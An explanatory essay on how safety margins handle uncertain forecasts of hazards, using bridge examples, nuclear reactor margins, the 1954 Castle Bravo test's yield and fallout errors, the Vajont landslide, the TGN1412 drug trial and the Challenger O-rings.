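# Safety margins when forecasts of hazardous outcomes are uncertain

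## What is a safety margin, and what does it protect against?

A safety margin is the gap people deliberately keep between what they forecast will happen and the level at which harm becomes unacceptable. Structural engineers keep one when they make a bridge stronger than its traffic requires. Toxicologists keep one when they permit a dose far smaller than any that harmed laboratory animals, and some AI developers now keep one between the abilities they measure in a new model and the level they consider dangerous. Builders have added spare strength since at least antiquity, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, but the earliest known engineering rules that specify how much to add date from the 1860s.

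An engineer expects the heaviest load of the year on a small road bridge to be 10 tonnes, and builds the bridge to hold 30. The 10 tonnes is the forecast. The 30 tonnes is the limit, the level of the outcome at which harm becomes unacceptable (here, the load at which the bridge begins to fail). The margin is the 20-tonne gap between them. The road authority will want to act before the load reaches 30 tonnes, so it might install a scale that lowers a barrier when the load reaches 20. A level like this, set below the limit, at which somebody acts is called a trigger. A trigger helps only if it is far enough below the limit for the action to take effect in time.

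Engineers can state the same margin as a difference (20 tonnes) or as a ratio (30 divided by 10, a safety factor of 3). A ratio suits errors that grow with the quantity being forecast, as when someone is habitually wrong by half, while a difference suits errors of a fixed size. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives aircraft spacing as an example of a margin stated as a distance. A margin can also be a time. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell discuss the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front, which is 50 metres at 60 km/h and 100 metres at 120 km/h. They suggest that two seconds would probably leave too little time for slow reactions, and that four would add little because three is already safe enough.

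Often nobody knows exactly where the point of failure is. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) defines a reactor's margin as the difference or ratio between the value at which a component fails and the actual value in the plant, but notes that in many cases engineers know neither precisely. Regulators therefore set a cautious limit, short of the value at which they expect damage, such as 1,200°C for the metal tubes around the fuel, and engineers measure the margin up to that limit. A reactor that reached 1,200°C would have no official margin left, but its operators might still be able to cool the fuel. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) warns that some experts measure the margin to the regulator's limit and others to a point beyond it, so two people can discuss "the margin" and mean different things.

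### Heavy lorries, weak steel and a swinging deck

The bridge can fail in at least three quite different ways, and the one gap of 20 tonnes has to cover them all.

The simplest source of uncertainty is natural variation, also called aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. Most lorries are light, but occasionally a quarry sends a heavy one. Loads differ from day to day even when the engineer has made no mistake. Weighing more lorries would tell the engineer more exactly how often a heavy one comes, but the loads would still vary. The review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes more generally that more data may improve the estimate of the distribution, but the variability itself remains.

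Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into the calculation. Suppose the engineer took the strength of the steel from a table, but the batch that arrived was a third weaker, so the bridge holds only 20 tonnes. The steel's strength doesn't change from day to day; the engineer has the wrong figure for it, and testing a sample would have corrected it. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) uses a levee to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from natural variation. The highest water level varies from year to year, while uncertainty about the level the levee can withstand, and about the figures that describe how often high water comes, is due to limited knowledge. The distinction is not always clear, since steel strength varies from batch to batch for the mill but is a single unknown number for the owner of one bridge.

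Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the calculation includes the right processes. The engineer has treated the load as a dead weight. But a bridge deck has a natural rhythm at which it swings, and if wind or marching feet push it at that rhythm, each push adds to the last swing. This is called resonance, and it could bring the bridge down under a load of 5 tonnes. Measuring lorry weights or testing steel samples more carefully would not have revealed the danger, because the calculation had no term for swinging. Calculations can also leave out changes in human behaviour. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, so any estimate of the safety gained would be wrong if it assumed they would drive as before.

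Other authorities divide the subject slightly differently. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, adds "completeness" as a category alongside parameters and models, and *Don't know, can't know* (2011) places two further levels of uncertainty outside the model. Hansson, following standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists five things that a safety factor should compensate for: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can help estimate the first two. The other three are mistakes in the theory or its use, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

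The Joint Committee on Structural Safety drafts model rules for engineers. Its *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* acknowledges that the figures in the committee's code leave out gross errors, and names such errors as one of the main reasons why calculated probabilities of failure differ from the failure rates engineers see.

### "We expect 6" and "it cannot exceed 6"

The margin a forecast needs depends on the type of forecast. A point forecast is a single best guess, such as "we expect 6 tonnes". A range gives a low and a high value, and should come with a statement of how often the outcome will fall between them. An upper bound is a value the forecaster believes the outcome will not exceed, or will exceed only with some small stated chance.

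A forecaster who says "we expect 6" is giving the middle of the possible loads, and perhaps half of them are higher. The safety margin then has to cover both the ordinary scatter of loads and any error in the forecast. If the forecaster instead says "it cannot exceed 6", they claim to have allowed for the scatter already, so the margin need only cover the chance that the claim is false. People easily shorten both forecasts to "6" in conversation, and a planner who mistakes an honest best guess for a bound will build too weakly.

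Nuclear engineers have used two approaches to safety margins. In the 1970s they calculated accidents with deliberately pessimistic assumptions at almost every step, hoping that a real accident would be no worse than the result. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that nobody could prove this worked, because a reactor does not respond in proportion to each change and the effects of separate allowances do not necessarily add up. The calculations also did not show how far the plant was from its limit. Later methods estimate the most realistic value and state its uncertainty. One technique runs the simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and takes the worst result, which has a 95% chance of lying above at least 95% of all the results the simulation could give. This bound is much better justified, but it applies only to the simulation's results, which may differ from what the reactor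 would do.

As a side effect of the change, some operators found that the realistic forecast was lower than the pessimistic one, said that this had "liberated" margin, and used it to run their plants harder. The official gap might look much as it had before, but the new forecast had none of the considerable hidden caution in the old one.

A margin can be described more exactly by the exceedance probability, which is the chance that the outcome goes above a given level. Suppose the heaviest load on the bridge each year follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 10 tonnes and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 4 tonnes. The chance of a load above 30 tonnes in any year is then about one in 3.5 million. The same margin of 20 tonnes above the average gives less protection if the spread is wider.

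The gap between a forecast and a limit can mislead when it is not compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency includes a worked example, a study of how a 4.5% power increase at the South Korean reactor Kori 3 would affect the margin on fuel-tube temperature in accidents that drain the cooling water. Before the increase, the forecast temperature was 356 degrees below the limit for a large pipe break and 385 degrees below it for a small break in which high-pressure emergency cooling also failed. The small break looked safer by that measure, but its calculated temperatures had a standard deviation of 75 degrees, compared with only about 6 for the large break. Measured in standard deviations, the margin was 59 for the large break and about 5 for the small one.

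The power increase then cut the small-break gap by less than a fifth, to 317 degrees, but it also widened the spread, leaving a margin of 3.3 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, this raises the probability of exceeding the limit in such an accident from roughly one in 7 million to one in 1,900, a much larger change than the drop in degrees suggests. The plant's own risk assessment rates the accident as extremely rare. The study judged all of these margins adequate, and it may well have been right.

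These probabilities are only as reliable as their inputs. Suppose the engineer in the bridge example sees a 5% chance that the steel is weak and the limit is really 20 tonnes. With weak steel, the yearly chance of a load past the limit is about one in 160. Multiplying that by 5% gives an overall chance of about one in 3,200, a thousand times worse than before, and almost all of it comes from the doubt about the steel. This is why the Agency recommends that analysts keep uncertainty about parameters separate from natural variation. They fix one set of values for the uncertain parameters, calculate the chance of failure from natural variation alone, then repeat with other sets and see how much the results vary. The combined figure alone doesn't show that this bridge is either very safe or rather dangerous, or that a cheap test would show which.

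The shape of the curve matters just as much. Loads cannot fall below zero and sometimes run high, so a lopsided curve, such as the gamma or the lognormal, may fit them better than a bell curve. With the same average of 10 tonnes and spread of 4, the chance of a load above 30 tonnes is about one in 3.5 million on the bell curve, one in 3,900 on the gamma and one in 860 on the lognormal. Hansson notes that engineers often have too few measurements to choose between the gamma and the lognormal, because the two barely differ in the middle, where nearly all measurements lie.

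### Why the best estimate is the wrong number to build to

If the engineer had built the bridge to hold exactly 10 tonnes, it would have met a load beyond its strength in about half of all years, even if the forecast was sound. A forecast is usually considered best when it is as likely to be too high as too low, or when its errors cancel out on average. By that standard, overestimating the load by a tonne is as bad as underestimating it by a tonne. For a bridge, underestimating is much worse because the bridge could collapse under a lorry, whereas overestimating only wastes some steel.

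If each tonne of missing strength costs 99 times as much as each tonne of spare strength, extra steel is worth adding until the chance of a load beyond the bridge's strength has fallen to one in a hundred. On the bell curve above, that means building for a little over 19 tonnes, nearly twice the best estimate, before allowing for any error in the forecast. Design rules for structures build in this caution from the start. According to Clausen and Cantwell, the engineer normally begins with a load that would be exceeded only 5% of the time and a strength that 95% of the material would reach, then applies safety factors on top of those.

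Hansson argues that separate safety margins are needed even after a thorough calculation of costs and probabilities, because the calculation may be wrong. In his example, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and the risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because an error in the analysis would lead to disaster. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which cost little compared with the ship, but taken alone it would justify almost any precaution against almost anything. Hansson accepts in *Safety Factors* that reserves can also be a disadvantage. A tree with a very thick trunk withstands storms but may lose the competition for light to a thinner, taller neighbour.

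The structural engineers on the Joint Committee take a different view from his. They argue in the JCSS text that every method requires judgement, that stating a probability at least makes that judgement visible, and that returning to fixed rules merely because data are scarce is not realistic. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors, with the factors covering dangers to which nobody can attach a meaningful probability. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how large a safety factor should be, and the size is hardest to set when the factor protects against unknown errors.

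The outcomes of earlier forecasts are evidence of accuracy that does not depend on the forecaster's own calculation. The error ratio is the actual outcome divided by the forecast outcome. If the bridge's heaviest load turns out to be 14 tonnes against a forecast of 10, the error ratio is 1.4. A safety factor of 3 can absorb any error ratio below 3, provided the engineer is right about the limit. With the weak steel, the bridge can absorb only ratios below 2. Engineers have a long record of these ratios for road bridges. People who forecast something new have a short record or none, and may learn their error ratio only from the event itself, as the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb did in 1954.

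## What went wrong in the forecasts for the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test?

Castle Bravo was the first of six US hydrogen bomb tests in the Marshall Islands in the spring of 1954. Its designers at the Los Alamos laboratory expected it to release about 6 megatons of energy (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), but it released 15. Over the next day, fallout (radioactive dust from the explosion) landed on hundreds of people on islands up to 315 miles away. Most of the harm came from a mistake about where in the mushroom cloud the dangerous dust would be. The size of the explosion and a change in the wind, which many accounts blame, also played some part.

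### The forecast and the precautions

Sources disagree about the forecast yield. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial reference site, gives a best guess of 6 megatons and a range of 4 to 8. *Castle Bravo revisited*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), treats 6 as the maximum prediction. But *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that Los Alamos sent the safety staff a telegram on 18 February, less than two weeks before the test, giving an upper limit of 15 megatons. Los Alamos did not expect a yield that high but thought the staff should allow for it. These accounts can be reconciled if the designers thought 4 to 8 megatons likely and 15 the highest yield possible. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, and their book is partly a defence of the people who ran the test. But it cites the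 telegram, which makes it the best source on what the safety staff knew.

The joint military and scientific task force that ran the tests had a sensible rule of protecting people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. In December 1953, William Ogle, who led the scientific group, went further and set the distances for aircraft using his own upper limit of more than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths on the day of the test.

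The fallout precautions relied on evidence from Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton device that the United States had exploded in November 1952 at Enewetak, another atoll in the Marshalls. Nobody knew what the fallout from such a large explosion would be like, so before the test the task force moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship for three days. After the explosion, scientists could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. Many concluded that a very large explosion throws its dust into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, and that the dust stays there until it has lost most of its radioactivity.

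According to *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014), the wind had carried most of the fallout from the Mike test north over open sea, and the scientists had mapped only the small part that went south. They mistook a lack of measurements for a lack of fallout. Partly because of Mike and partly because budgets had shrunk, the planners of the Castle tests were told to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. They moved nobody from the inhabited atolls near Bikini, where Bravo was to explode.

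To forecast the fallout, the task force measured the wind at each height with balloons, assumed that dust sinks at 5,000 feet an hour, and worked out where it would drift on the way down. Few large bombs had gone off at ground level, so the planners added three safety margins. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of the usual 6. They included particles down to 70 micrometres across (about the width of a human hair) instead of 100, which doubled the danger area on the map. They also widened that area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10, to allow for the dust spreading. Using winds measured 45 minutes before the shot, the task force expected the line of heaviest fallout to pass at least 45 miles from any inhabited atoll.

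### What happened on 1 March

The bomb exploded on an artificial island on Bikini's reef at 6:45 a.m. The fireball drew up about ten million tons of pulverised coral, and within ten minutes the head of the cloud was 75 miles wide. By late morning a fine powder was settling on Rongelap, whose people had no instructions about fallout. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative.

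The task force had a radiation monitor on Rongerik, a nearby atoll where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. At 2:50 in the afternoon, the reading went past the monitor's maximum of 100 milliroentgens an hour (the roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure). Commanders calculated that a rate of 100 at that hour would lead to a lifetime dose below 3.9 roentgens, the limit for their own staff, and decided to wait for more information. But the monitor couldn't record rates above 100, so the actual rate could have been higher. An officer who landed the next day, when the rate had fallen considerably, measured 1,800 to 2,400 milliroentgens an hour outdoors.

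A tracking aircraft reported clean air while commanders believed it was near Rongerik, but it had never gone there. Two urgent orders for further surveys sat in the flagship's radio room for about 12 hours. The monitor should have triggered the evacuations, but they did not begin until the following day.

The table gives the main groups exposed. The numbers of islanders come from the official test history, *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982), and from Kunkle and Ristvet. Most of the doses come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Some sources give doses in rads, which are nearly the same as roentgens for this kind of radiation.

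| Group | People | Estimated dose (roentgens or rads) | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap islanders | 64 | 175 | 3 March |
| Rongelap islanders fishing at Ailinginae | 18 | 69 | 3 March |
| Utirik islanders | 157 | 14 | 4 March |
| US servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | about 78 | 2 March |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat | 23 | 300 | Sailed home |

The task force left another 401 people, by its own count, on Ailuk because it expected them to receive less than 20 roentgens. Three sailors from the boat pool at Bikini had badge readings of 85 to 95 roentgens, and 37 men on two Navy ships had small skin burns from the dust. One of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew later died, but it is still disputed whether the radiation or his medical treatment killed him. Wellerstein describes terrible long-term health effects on many of the islanders.

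The villagers' dose could easily have been worse. Martin and Rowland's summary of the fallout includes another island in Rongelap Atoll, where nobody was living. It is about as far from Bikini as the village is, but four degrees further north as seen from Bikini. Anyone who had stayed on that island would eventually have received 4,200 roentgens, which is many times a lethal dose and twelve times the figure for the village.

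### How 6 megatons became 15

The bomb's main fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers wanted lithium-6, but the first American plant for separating it was just starting up, so Bravo's fuel was 37 to 40% lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7.

An ordinary atomic bomb inside the device first compresses and heats the fuel and floods it with neutrons. A neutron that hits a lithium-6 nucleus splits it into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The tritium fuses with deuterium, which releases a great deal of energy and a very fast neutron. Some of these fast neutrons make more tritium from lithium-6. Others split atoms in the jacket of natural uranium around the fuel, which releases more energy.

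The Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that the designers expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert. Slow neutrons do not break it up, because the reaction absorbs about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy. But the neutrons from fusion carry about 14 million electronvolts, enough to break lithium-7 into helium and tritium. This also releases a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6. The lithium-7, which was 60% of the lithium, therefore supplied extra tritium without using up neutrons. The extra tritium led to more fusion and more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium. Splitting uranium produced about 10 of the 15 megatons, and it is also the process that makes most of the radioactive debris.

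The designers probably didn't forget about lithium-7. In a comment below his 2013 essay, Wellerstein points out that they were already planning another test, Romeo, with natural lithium, which is more than 92% lithium-7. They must have made some estimate of how it would burn. They may therefore have badly misestimated a process they knew about rather than left it out of the calculation, but the sources are too thin to settle this.

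### Six forecasts and six results

The other Castle shots provide a small sample of how accurately the designers could forecast yields. The forecasts below come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the measured yields match those in Martin and Rowland. Most of the shots have two error ratios (measured yield divided by forecast) because the designers revised their forecasts after Bravo.

| Shot (1954) | Forecast before Bravo, megatons (range) | Forecast after Bravo, megatons (range) | Measured, megatons | Error ratio, first forecast | Error ratio, revised forecast |
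|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 | 2.5 | – |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 | 2.75 | 1.4 |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Union, 26 April | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Yankee, 5 May | – | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 | – | 1.4 |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 | 0.94 | 0.6–0.8 |

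Yankee has no first forecast because the designers replaced the original device after Bravo.

Romeo exceeded its first forecast by a larger factor than Bravo did, and Koon produced only a ninth of the yield its designers at the Livermore laboratory expected. Reportedly, neutrons from Koon's atomic trigger heated the fusion fuel too early, so the fuel compressed poorly. Koon's low yield was an error in the safe direction, but it shows that the designers could be wrong by a factor of nine.

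The forecast ranges were also poor. Of the five given before Bravo, only Nectar's contained the actual yield. After Bravo the designers widened their ranges, and four of the five revised ranges contained the yield, with Koon the exception. Union's range of 1 to 18 megatons reflected the designers' uncertainty, but it was not much use for deciding how far away to keep ships.

Union's fuel was 95% lithium-6, so it had very little lithium-7 to provide extra tritium, yet it produced about twice its first forecast. Lithium-7 was therefore probably not the only reason the calculations were too low. This is an inference from the table, and none of the histories gives a cause.

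Six shots are enough to show that the designers were overconfident before Bravo, but far too few to show how large an error could get. No yield was more than three times its forecast, but this does not show that a safety factor of 3 is adequate. If 39% of such forecasts were too low by more than that factor, six independent shots would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of including no such error, so the record cannot rule out even a failure rate that high. The six shots were also not independent. Romeo and Yankee had nearly identical casings, Bravo was a scaled-down version of Romeo, and all three contained a lot of lithium-7, so one mistake about lithium would make all three forecasts wrong.

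The yield forecast for the Mike test was almost perfect (10 megatons against 10.4 measured), but the misunderstanding of Mike's fallout led to the worst mistake at Bravo. An accurate yield forecast was not evidence that fallout forecasts would also be accurate.

### Where the dust came from

The fallout forecast assumed that the dangerous dust would start in a column 15 miles wide, reaching from the ground to the bottom of the stratosphere. The planners expected dust above that height to stay up. Even if it fell at the standard rate of 5,000 feet an hour, dust from 60,000 feet would take 12 hours to reach the ground, and they expected it to be too weak and scattered by then to matter.

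Most of the dust was in the head of the cloud, in the stratosphere, and much of it was coarse coral grit that fell quickly. Scientists later found particles half a millimetre across on Rongelap. The Navy's radiological laboratory reconstructed the event and put about 90% of the fallout in a cloud head 66 miles wide, with only 10% in the stem below. An Air Force reconstruction put 80% in the stem. Both fitted the readings from the islands reasonably well, so even after the explosion scientists could not tell from the land data which model was right. Kunkle and Ristvet side with the Navy. They cite the later Yankee shot, after which scientists sampled a wide area of sea and found the broad pattern that the Navy's model implied. They also cite flights through similar clouds in 1956, where the head measured five to ten times as radioactive as the stem.

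The three extra safety margins couldn't make up for this because they stretched and widened a fallout pattern that began in the wrong place. The line of heaviest fallout was 45 miles from Rongelap, which seemed safe for a source 7.5 miles in radius, but the real source had a radius of at least 33 miles. Kunkle and Ristvet find that extending the planners' danger area by the extra distance they allow for the cloud, about 40 miles, brings both Rongelap and Rongerik inside it.

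The task force's own report, written in April, found that the wind forecast was off by about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered, which was within the normal error of a wind forecast. Over the 110 miles to Rongelap, a 10-degree error moves the dust sideways by about 19 miles, roughly half the effect of the wider cloud. The error was also smaller than the 15 degrees the planners had added on each side for spreading. The winds at lower levels differed more from the forecast, but dust there soon sank into the trade winds, which carried it back towards Bikini. The story that the wind had shifted south began with Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who told it to the press on 31 March, and Wellerstein (2014) and the Nuclear Weapon Archive both give versions of it.

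Later accounts disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the fallout correctly. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, wrote that scaling up the fallout from a small Nevada test would have put the inhabited atolls in the danger area, and that nobody would have fired the bomb in that case. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the Navy laboratory had already done this calculation months before the shot and found the atolls outside the danger area. The Nevada explosion was 1.1 kilotons, so the calculation had to extrapolate by a factor of thousands in yield, and from dry desert to wet coral. However, Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the cloud from the Mike test, had written in July 1953 that fallout might have come from the cloud's head. The task force did not treat it as proven that the stratosphere would trap the debris, but it regarded the alternative as mostly an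 academic question.

Wellerstein calls the disaster "utterly avoidable", even with the uncertainty about yield and weather. He is probably right about Rongelap. Moving the people of Ujelang before the Mike test had only required admitting that nobody had a correct theory of fallout. Utirik is less clear, because it was about 315 miles away and a plan to evacuate only the nearest atolls would not have included it.

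### The same error against two margins

The yield was 2.5 times the best guess, but that factor has very different effects on blast and on fallout.

The energy of a blast spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of distance, so a bomb needs about eight times the energy to produce the same pressure twice as far away. The distance at which a given pressure occurs therefore grows with the cube root of the yield. The cube root of 2.5 is 1.36, so Bravo's blast reached only about 36% further than a 6-megaton blast would have.

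Suppose a 6-megaton explosion would damage aircraft out to 20 miles (an invented figure), and the planners keep them 30 miles away, a safety factor of 1.5. Damage distance grows with the cube root of the yield, so at 15 megatons it would reach 27 miles and the aircraft would still be safe. They would be safe up to about 20 megatons, because 1.5 cubed is nearly 3.4.

The amount of radioactive debris grows roughly in proportion to the yield if the same share of the energy comes from splitting uranium. If the wind and the shape of the cloud stay the same, every place under the cloud receives about 2.5 times the expected dose. Suppose planners expect an island to receive 2 roentgens and the limit is 3.9. Their safety factor is nearly 2, larger than the one for the aircraft, but the island's actual dose of 5 roentgens exceeds the limit.

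The problem was worse at Rongelap, where the planners expected almost no fallout. Multiplying their forecast by a safety factor would still have given a figure close to zero.

This scaling gives a rough estimate of how much the yield error contributed to the doses. If the yield had been 6 megatons and all else equal, the dose on Rongelap would have been about 70 rads instead of 175, still 18 times the task force's limit for its own staff. The dose on Utirik would have been between 5 and 6 rads, also above the limit. Kunkle and Ristvet likewise conclude that the atolls would have been contaminated at the design yield. They cite the 6.9-megaton Union test, which also produced a very large cloud in the stratosphere. However, that cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, compared with 75 for Bravo, so a smaller Bravo might have reduced doses on islands near the edge of the fallout pattern somewhat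 more than proportional scaling suggests.

If the planners had misjudged the yield but predicted the fallout cloud correctly, Rongelap and Rongerik would have been inside the danger area. The planners' rules did not allow inhabited islands there, so they would have had to wait for a better wind or move the people first. The fallout error therefore accounts for most of the harm on those two atolls, and the yield error made it perhaps two or three times worse. The slow response added to the harm. By the standard rule for fallout decay, evacuating Rongelap at dawn on 2 March instead of 3 March would have cut the dose its people received before leaving by about a third.

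Later shots support the view that yield was not the main factor in the dose on Rongelap. Aerial surveys put the dose there at 180 roentgens from Bravo and 11 from Romeo, which yielded 11 megatons. Koon, a failed test that exploded on land with a yield of 0.11 megatons, gave Rongelap 6 roentgens, while Yankee gave it less than 2 with more than 100 times Koon's yield. Romeo and Yankee were on barges, which put less coral into the cloud, and the winds differed each time. The figures are rough because Bravo had already contaminated the ground, but the differences are large.

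### Would a bigger zone have helped?

Before Bravo, the official Danger Area around the test site was a rectangle of about 335 by 150 miles, or some 50,000 square miles. Kunkle and Ristvet say its main purpose was to keep out spies. For fallout, the task force relied on a separate wedge, 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long, which it aligned with the forecast wind and searched for passing ships. After Bravo, the exclusion zone grew to 570,000 square miles, a circle 850 miles across, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

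Unlike a wedge, a circle works whichever way the wind blows and however wide the cloud spreads. If the circle had been in force on 1 March, centred on Bikini, it would have reached 425 miles in every direction. The *Lucky Dragon* was almost certainly well inside that distance, since its crew received a larger dose than the people of Rongelap. A warning and a thorough search would probably have kept the boat away.

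The zone would not have kept all ships out of the fallout. It reached the *Patapsco*, a Navy tanker on its way to Hawaii, more than 560 nautical miles from the explosion. A search aircraft had advised the ship to turn east, which probably put it close to the line of heaviest fallout. Martin and Rowland estimate that a sailor who spent eight hours a day on deck received 3.3 roentgens, just under the limit.

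The larger circle would not have protected the islanders by itself, because an exclusion zone keeps ships and aircraft out but does not move the people who live inside it. Rongelap, Rongerik, Ailinginae, Utirik and Ailuk were all within 425 miles of Bikini. In 1953 officials had moved the planned edge of the Danger Area west so that the people of Rongelap could keep fishing and gathering breadfruit at Ailinginae. To protect everyone inside the larger circle, the task force would have had to evacuate all its inhabited atolls or keep ships ready to do so within hours. These atolls included Kwajalein, 275 miles from the explosion, where several thousand people were living when officials rejected it as a test site in 1947.

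## How far off have forecasts of other hazards been?

Some forecasts about reservoirs, drugs and rockets have failed as badly as the one for Castle Bravo. In each case below, the people in charge believed they had a generous margin.

### The safe water level at Vajont

In 1959 SADE, the electricity company for north-eastern Italy, finished a dam 262 metres high across the Vajont gorge in the Alps. Its crest was 725.5 metres above sea level. SADE began filling the reservoir in February 1960, and that October a crack about 2 kilometres long opened on Monte Toc, the mountain above the left bank. In November at least 700,000 cubic metres of the slope came down. SADE lowered the water and asked its research centre to find out what a larger landslide would do.

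Genevois and Tecca (2013), in *The Vajont Landslide*, describe tests in which researchers built a scale model of the reservoir, used rounded gravel for the rock, and assumed two separate slides of 20 to 40 million cubic metres each. The resulting wave was 30 metres high, according to Scientific American's *October 9, 1963*. With the water at 700 metres above sea level, the worst slide pushed only about 20,000 cubic metres of water over the dam. In July 1962 the engineers therefore took 700 metres, about 25 metres below the crest, as a cautious level.

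SADE exceeded this level, letting the water rise to 710 metres in early September 1963 while the slope was accelerating. It started lowering the water at the end of the month. On the morning of 9 October, the engineer in charge of the site wrote that he intended to reach 695 metres "in order to have a safety margin in case of waves". *Vajont Dam (Italy, 1963)*, a case study of the disaster, puts the water at 700.4 metres, nearly back to the recommended level, when the slope gave way that night.

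About 270 million cubic metres of rock came down in one piece, nearly twice the volume of water the reservoir was designed to hold. It drove roughly 30 million cubic metres of water over the dam. The dam survived, but the water destroyed the town of Longarone and several villages and killed about 2,000 people.

The slide was about seven times the largest one in the tests, and the water that went over the dam was 1,500 times the forecast. The spill forecast was much further off because of the 25-metre gap between the water and the crest. That gap would have held back nearly all of a small wave, so the forecast spill was tiny, but it made little difference to a wave that cleared the crest by more than 100 metres. The extra 5 metres that the engineer wanted would have made almost no difference either.

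The engineers had good reason to suspect a bigger slide. Leopold Müller, one of their consultants, had estimated in February 1961 that about 200 million cubic metres were moving, but he thought the mass had split into parts that would fall at different times. The tests were based on a similar assumption about much less rock, so the safe level depended on the slide falling in parts.

The forecast also affected who left. Two days before the slide, the authorities evacuated the slopes of Monte Toc but not Longarone, which was below the dam. According to the same case study, telephone messages on the last evening warned of perhaps "a little water over the dam" and said there was no cause for alarm. The messages were a fair summary of the model tests. In 1965 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. A court convicted three engineers in 1968, though one won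 his appeal.

### One five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by attaching to CD28, a molecule on their surface. Doctors in London first gave it to people on 13 March 2006. The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reported that all six volunteers who received it developed life-threatening reactions, while two who received a placebo did not. The six volunteers' immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines, which damaged their organs.

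Before the TGN1412 drug trial, monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without apparent harm. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller, according to Attarwala's *TGN1412 From Discovery to Disaster*. That margin is five times the hundredfold factor that toxicologists often use. The UK government's expert group found that the company had met the regulations of the time, but that its animal and laboratory studies had not predicted a safe dose, according to Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial*.

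The part of CD28 that sticks out of the cell is the same in these monkeys and in people, which is why the monkeys had seemed a good substitute, but the two species differ in which cells carry it. Human effector memory T cells, which remember past infections and respond to them quickly, carry CD28 and can release large amounts of cytokines. In the monkeys these cells lack CD28, so the drug could not activate them at any dose. The 50 milligrams given to the monkeys was therefore almost no guide to the danger to people, even when divided by 500. Later laboratory work suggested that the volunteers had received close to the dose that stimulates the human immune system most.

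Other tests had been just as reassuring. Rodents given a matching antibody did not have the reaction, and neither did human blood cells in a dish. A team of 20 at the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control took six months to reproduce it in human cells, which they did by fixing the antibody to a surface instead of letting it float freely. All three kinds of test had missed the reaction, each for a different reason.

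According to the clinical-trials site MedPath, regulators afterwards introduced a different way of choosing a first dose, based on the minimum anticipated biological effect level. The older method starts from the highest dose that did no harm in animals and divides it by a safety factor. The newer one starts from the lowest dose that scientists expect to have any effect in a person, good or bad, which they estimate from evidence such as how much of the drug attaches to its target in human cells. A drug that acts at very low doses then gets a very low first dose, even if animals tolerated much higher ones.

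The newer method still depends on choosing the right test. If scientists had based the dose only on the early tests with human blood cells, which showed no reaction, they could have set it much too high. The reforms also called for more cautious trial designs, which rely less on the forecast. If doctors treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next, a bad forecast harms one person instead of six.

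### Feynman and the eroded O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints, but gas had partly eroded some of the rings on earlier flights.

Before the launch, officials considered the damage from a flight a year earlier, when erosion had eaten through one-third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep. The officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

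The physicist Richard Feynman objected to this in his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident. He compared the O-ring to a bridge. If an ordinary load cracks a beam one-third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers had misunderstood the joint.

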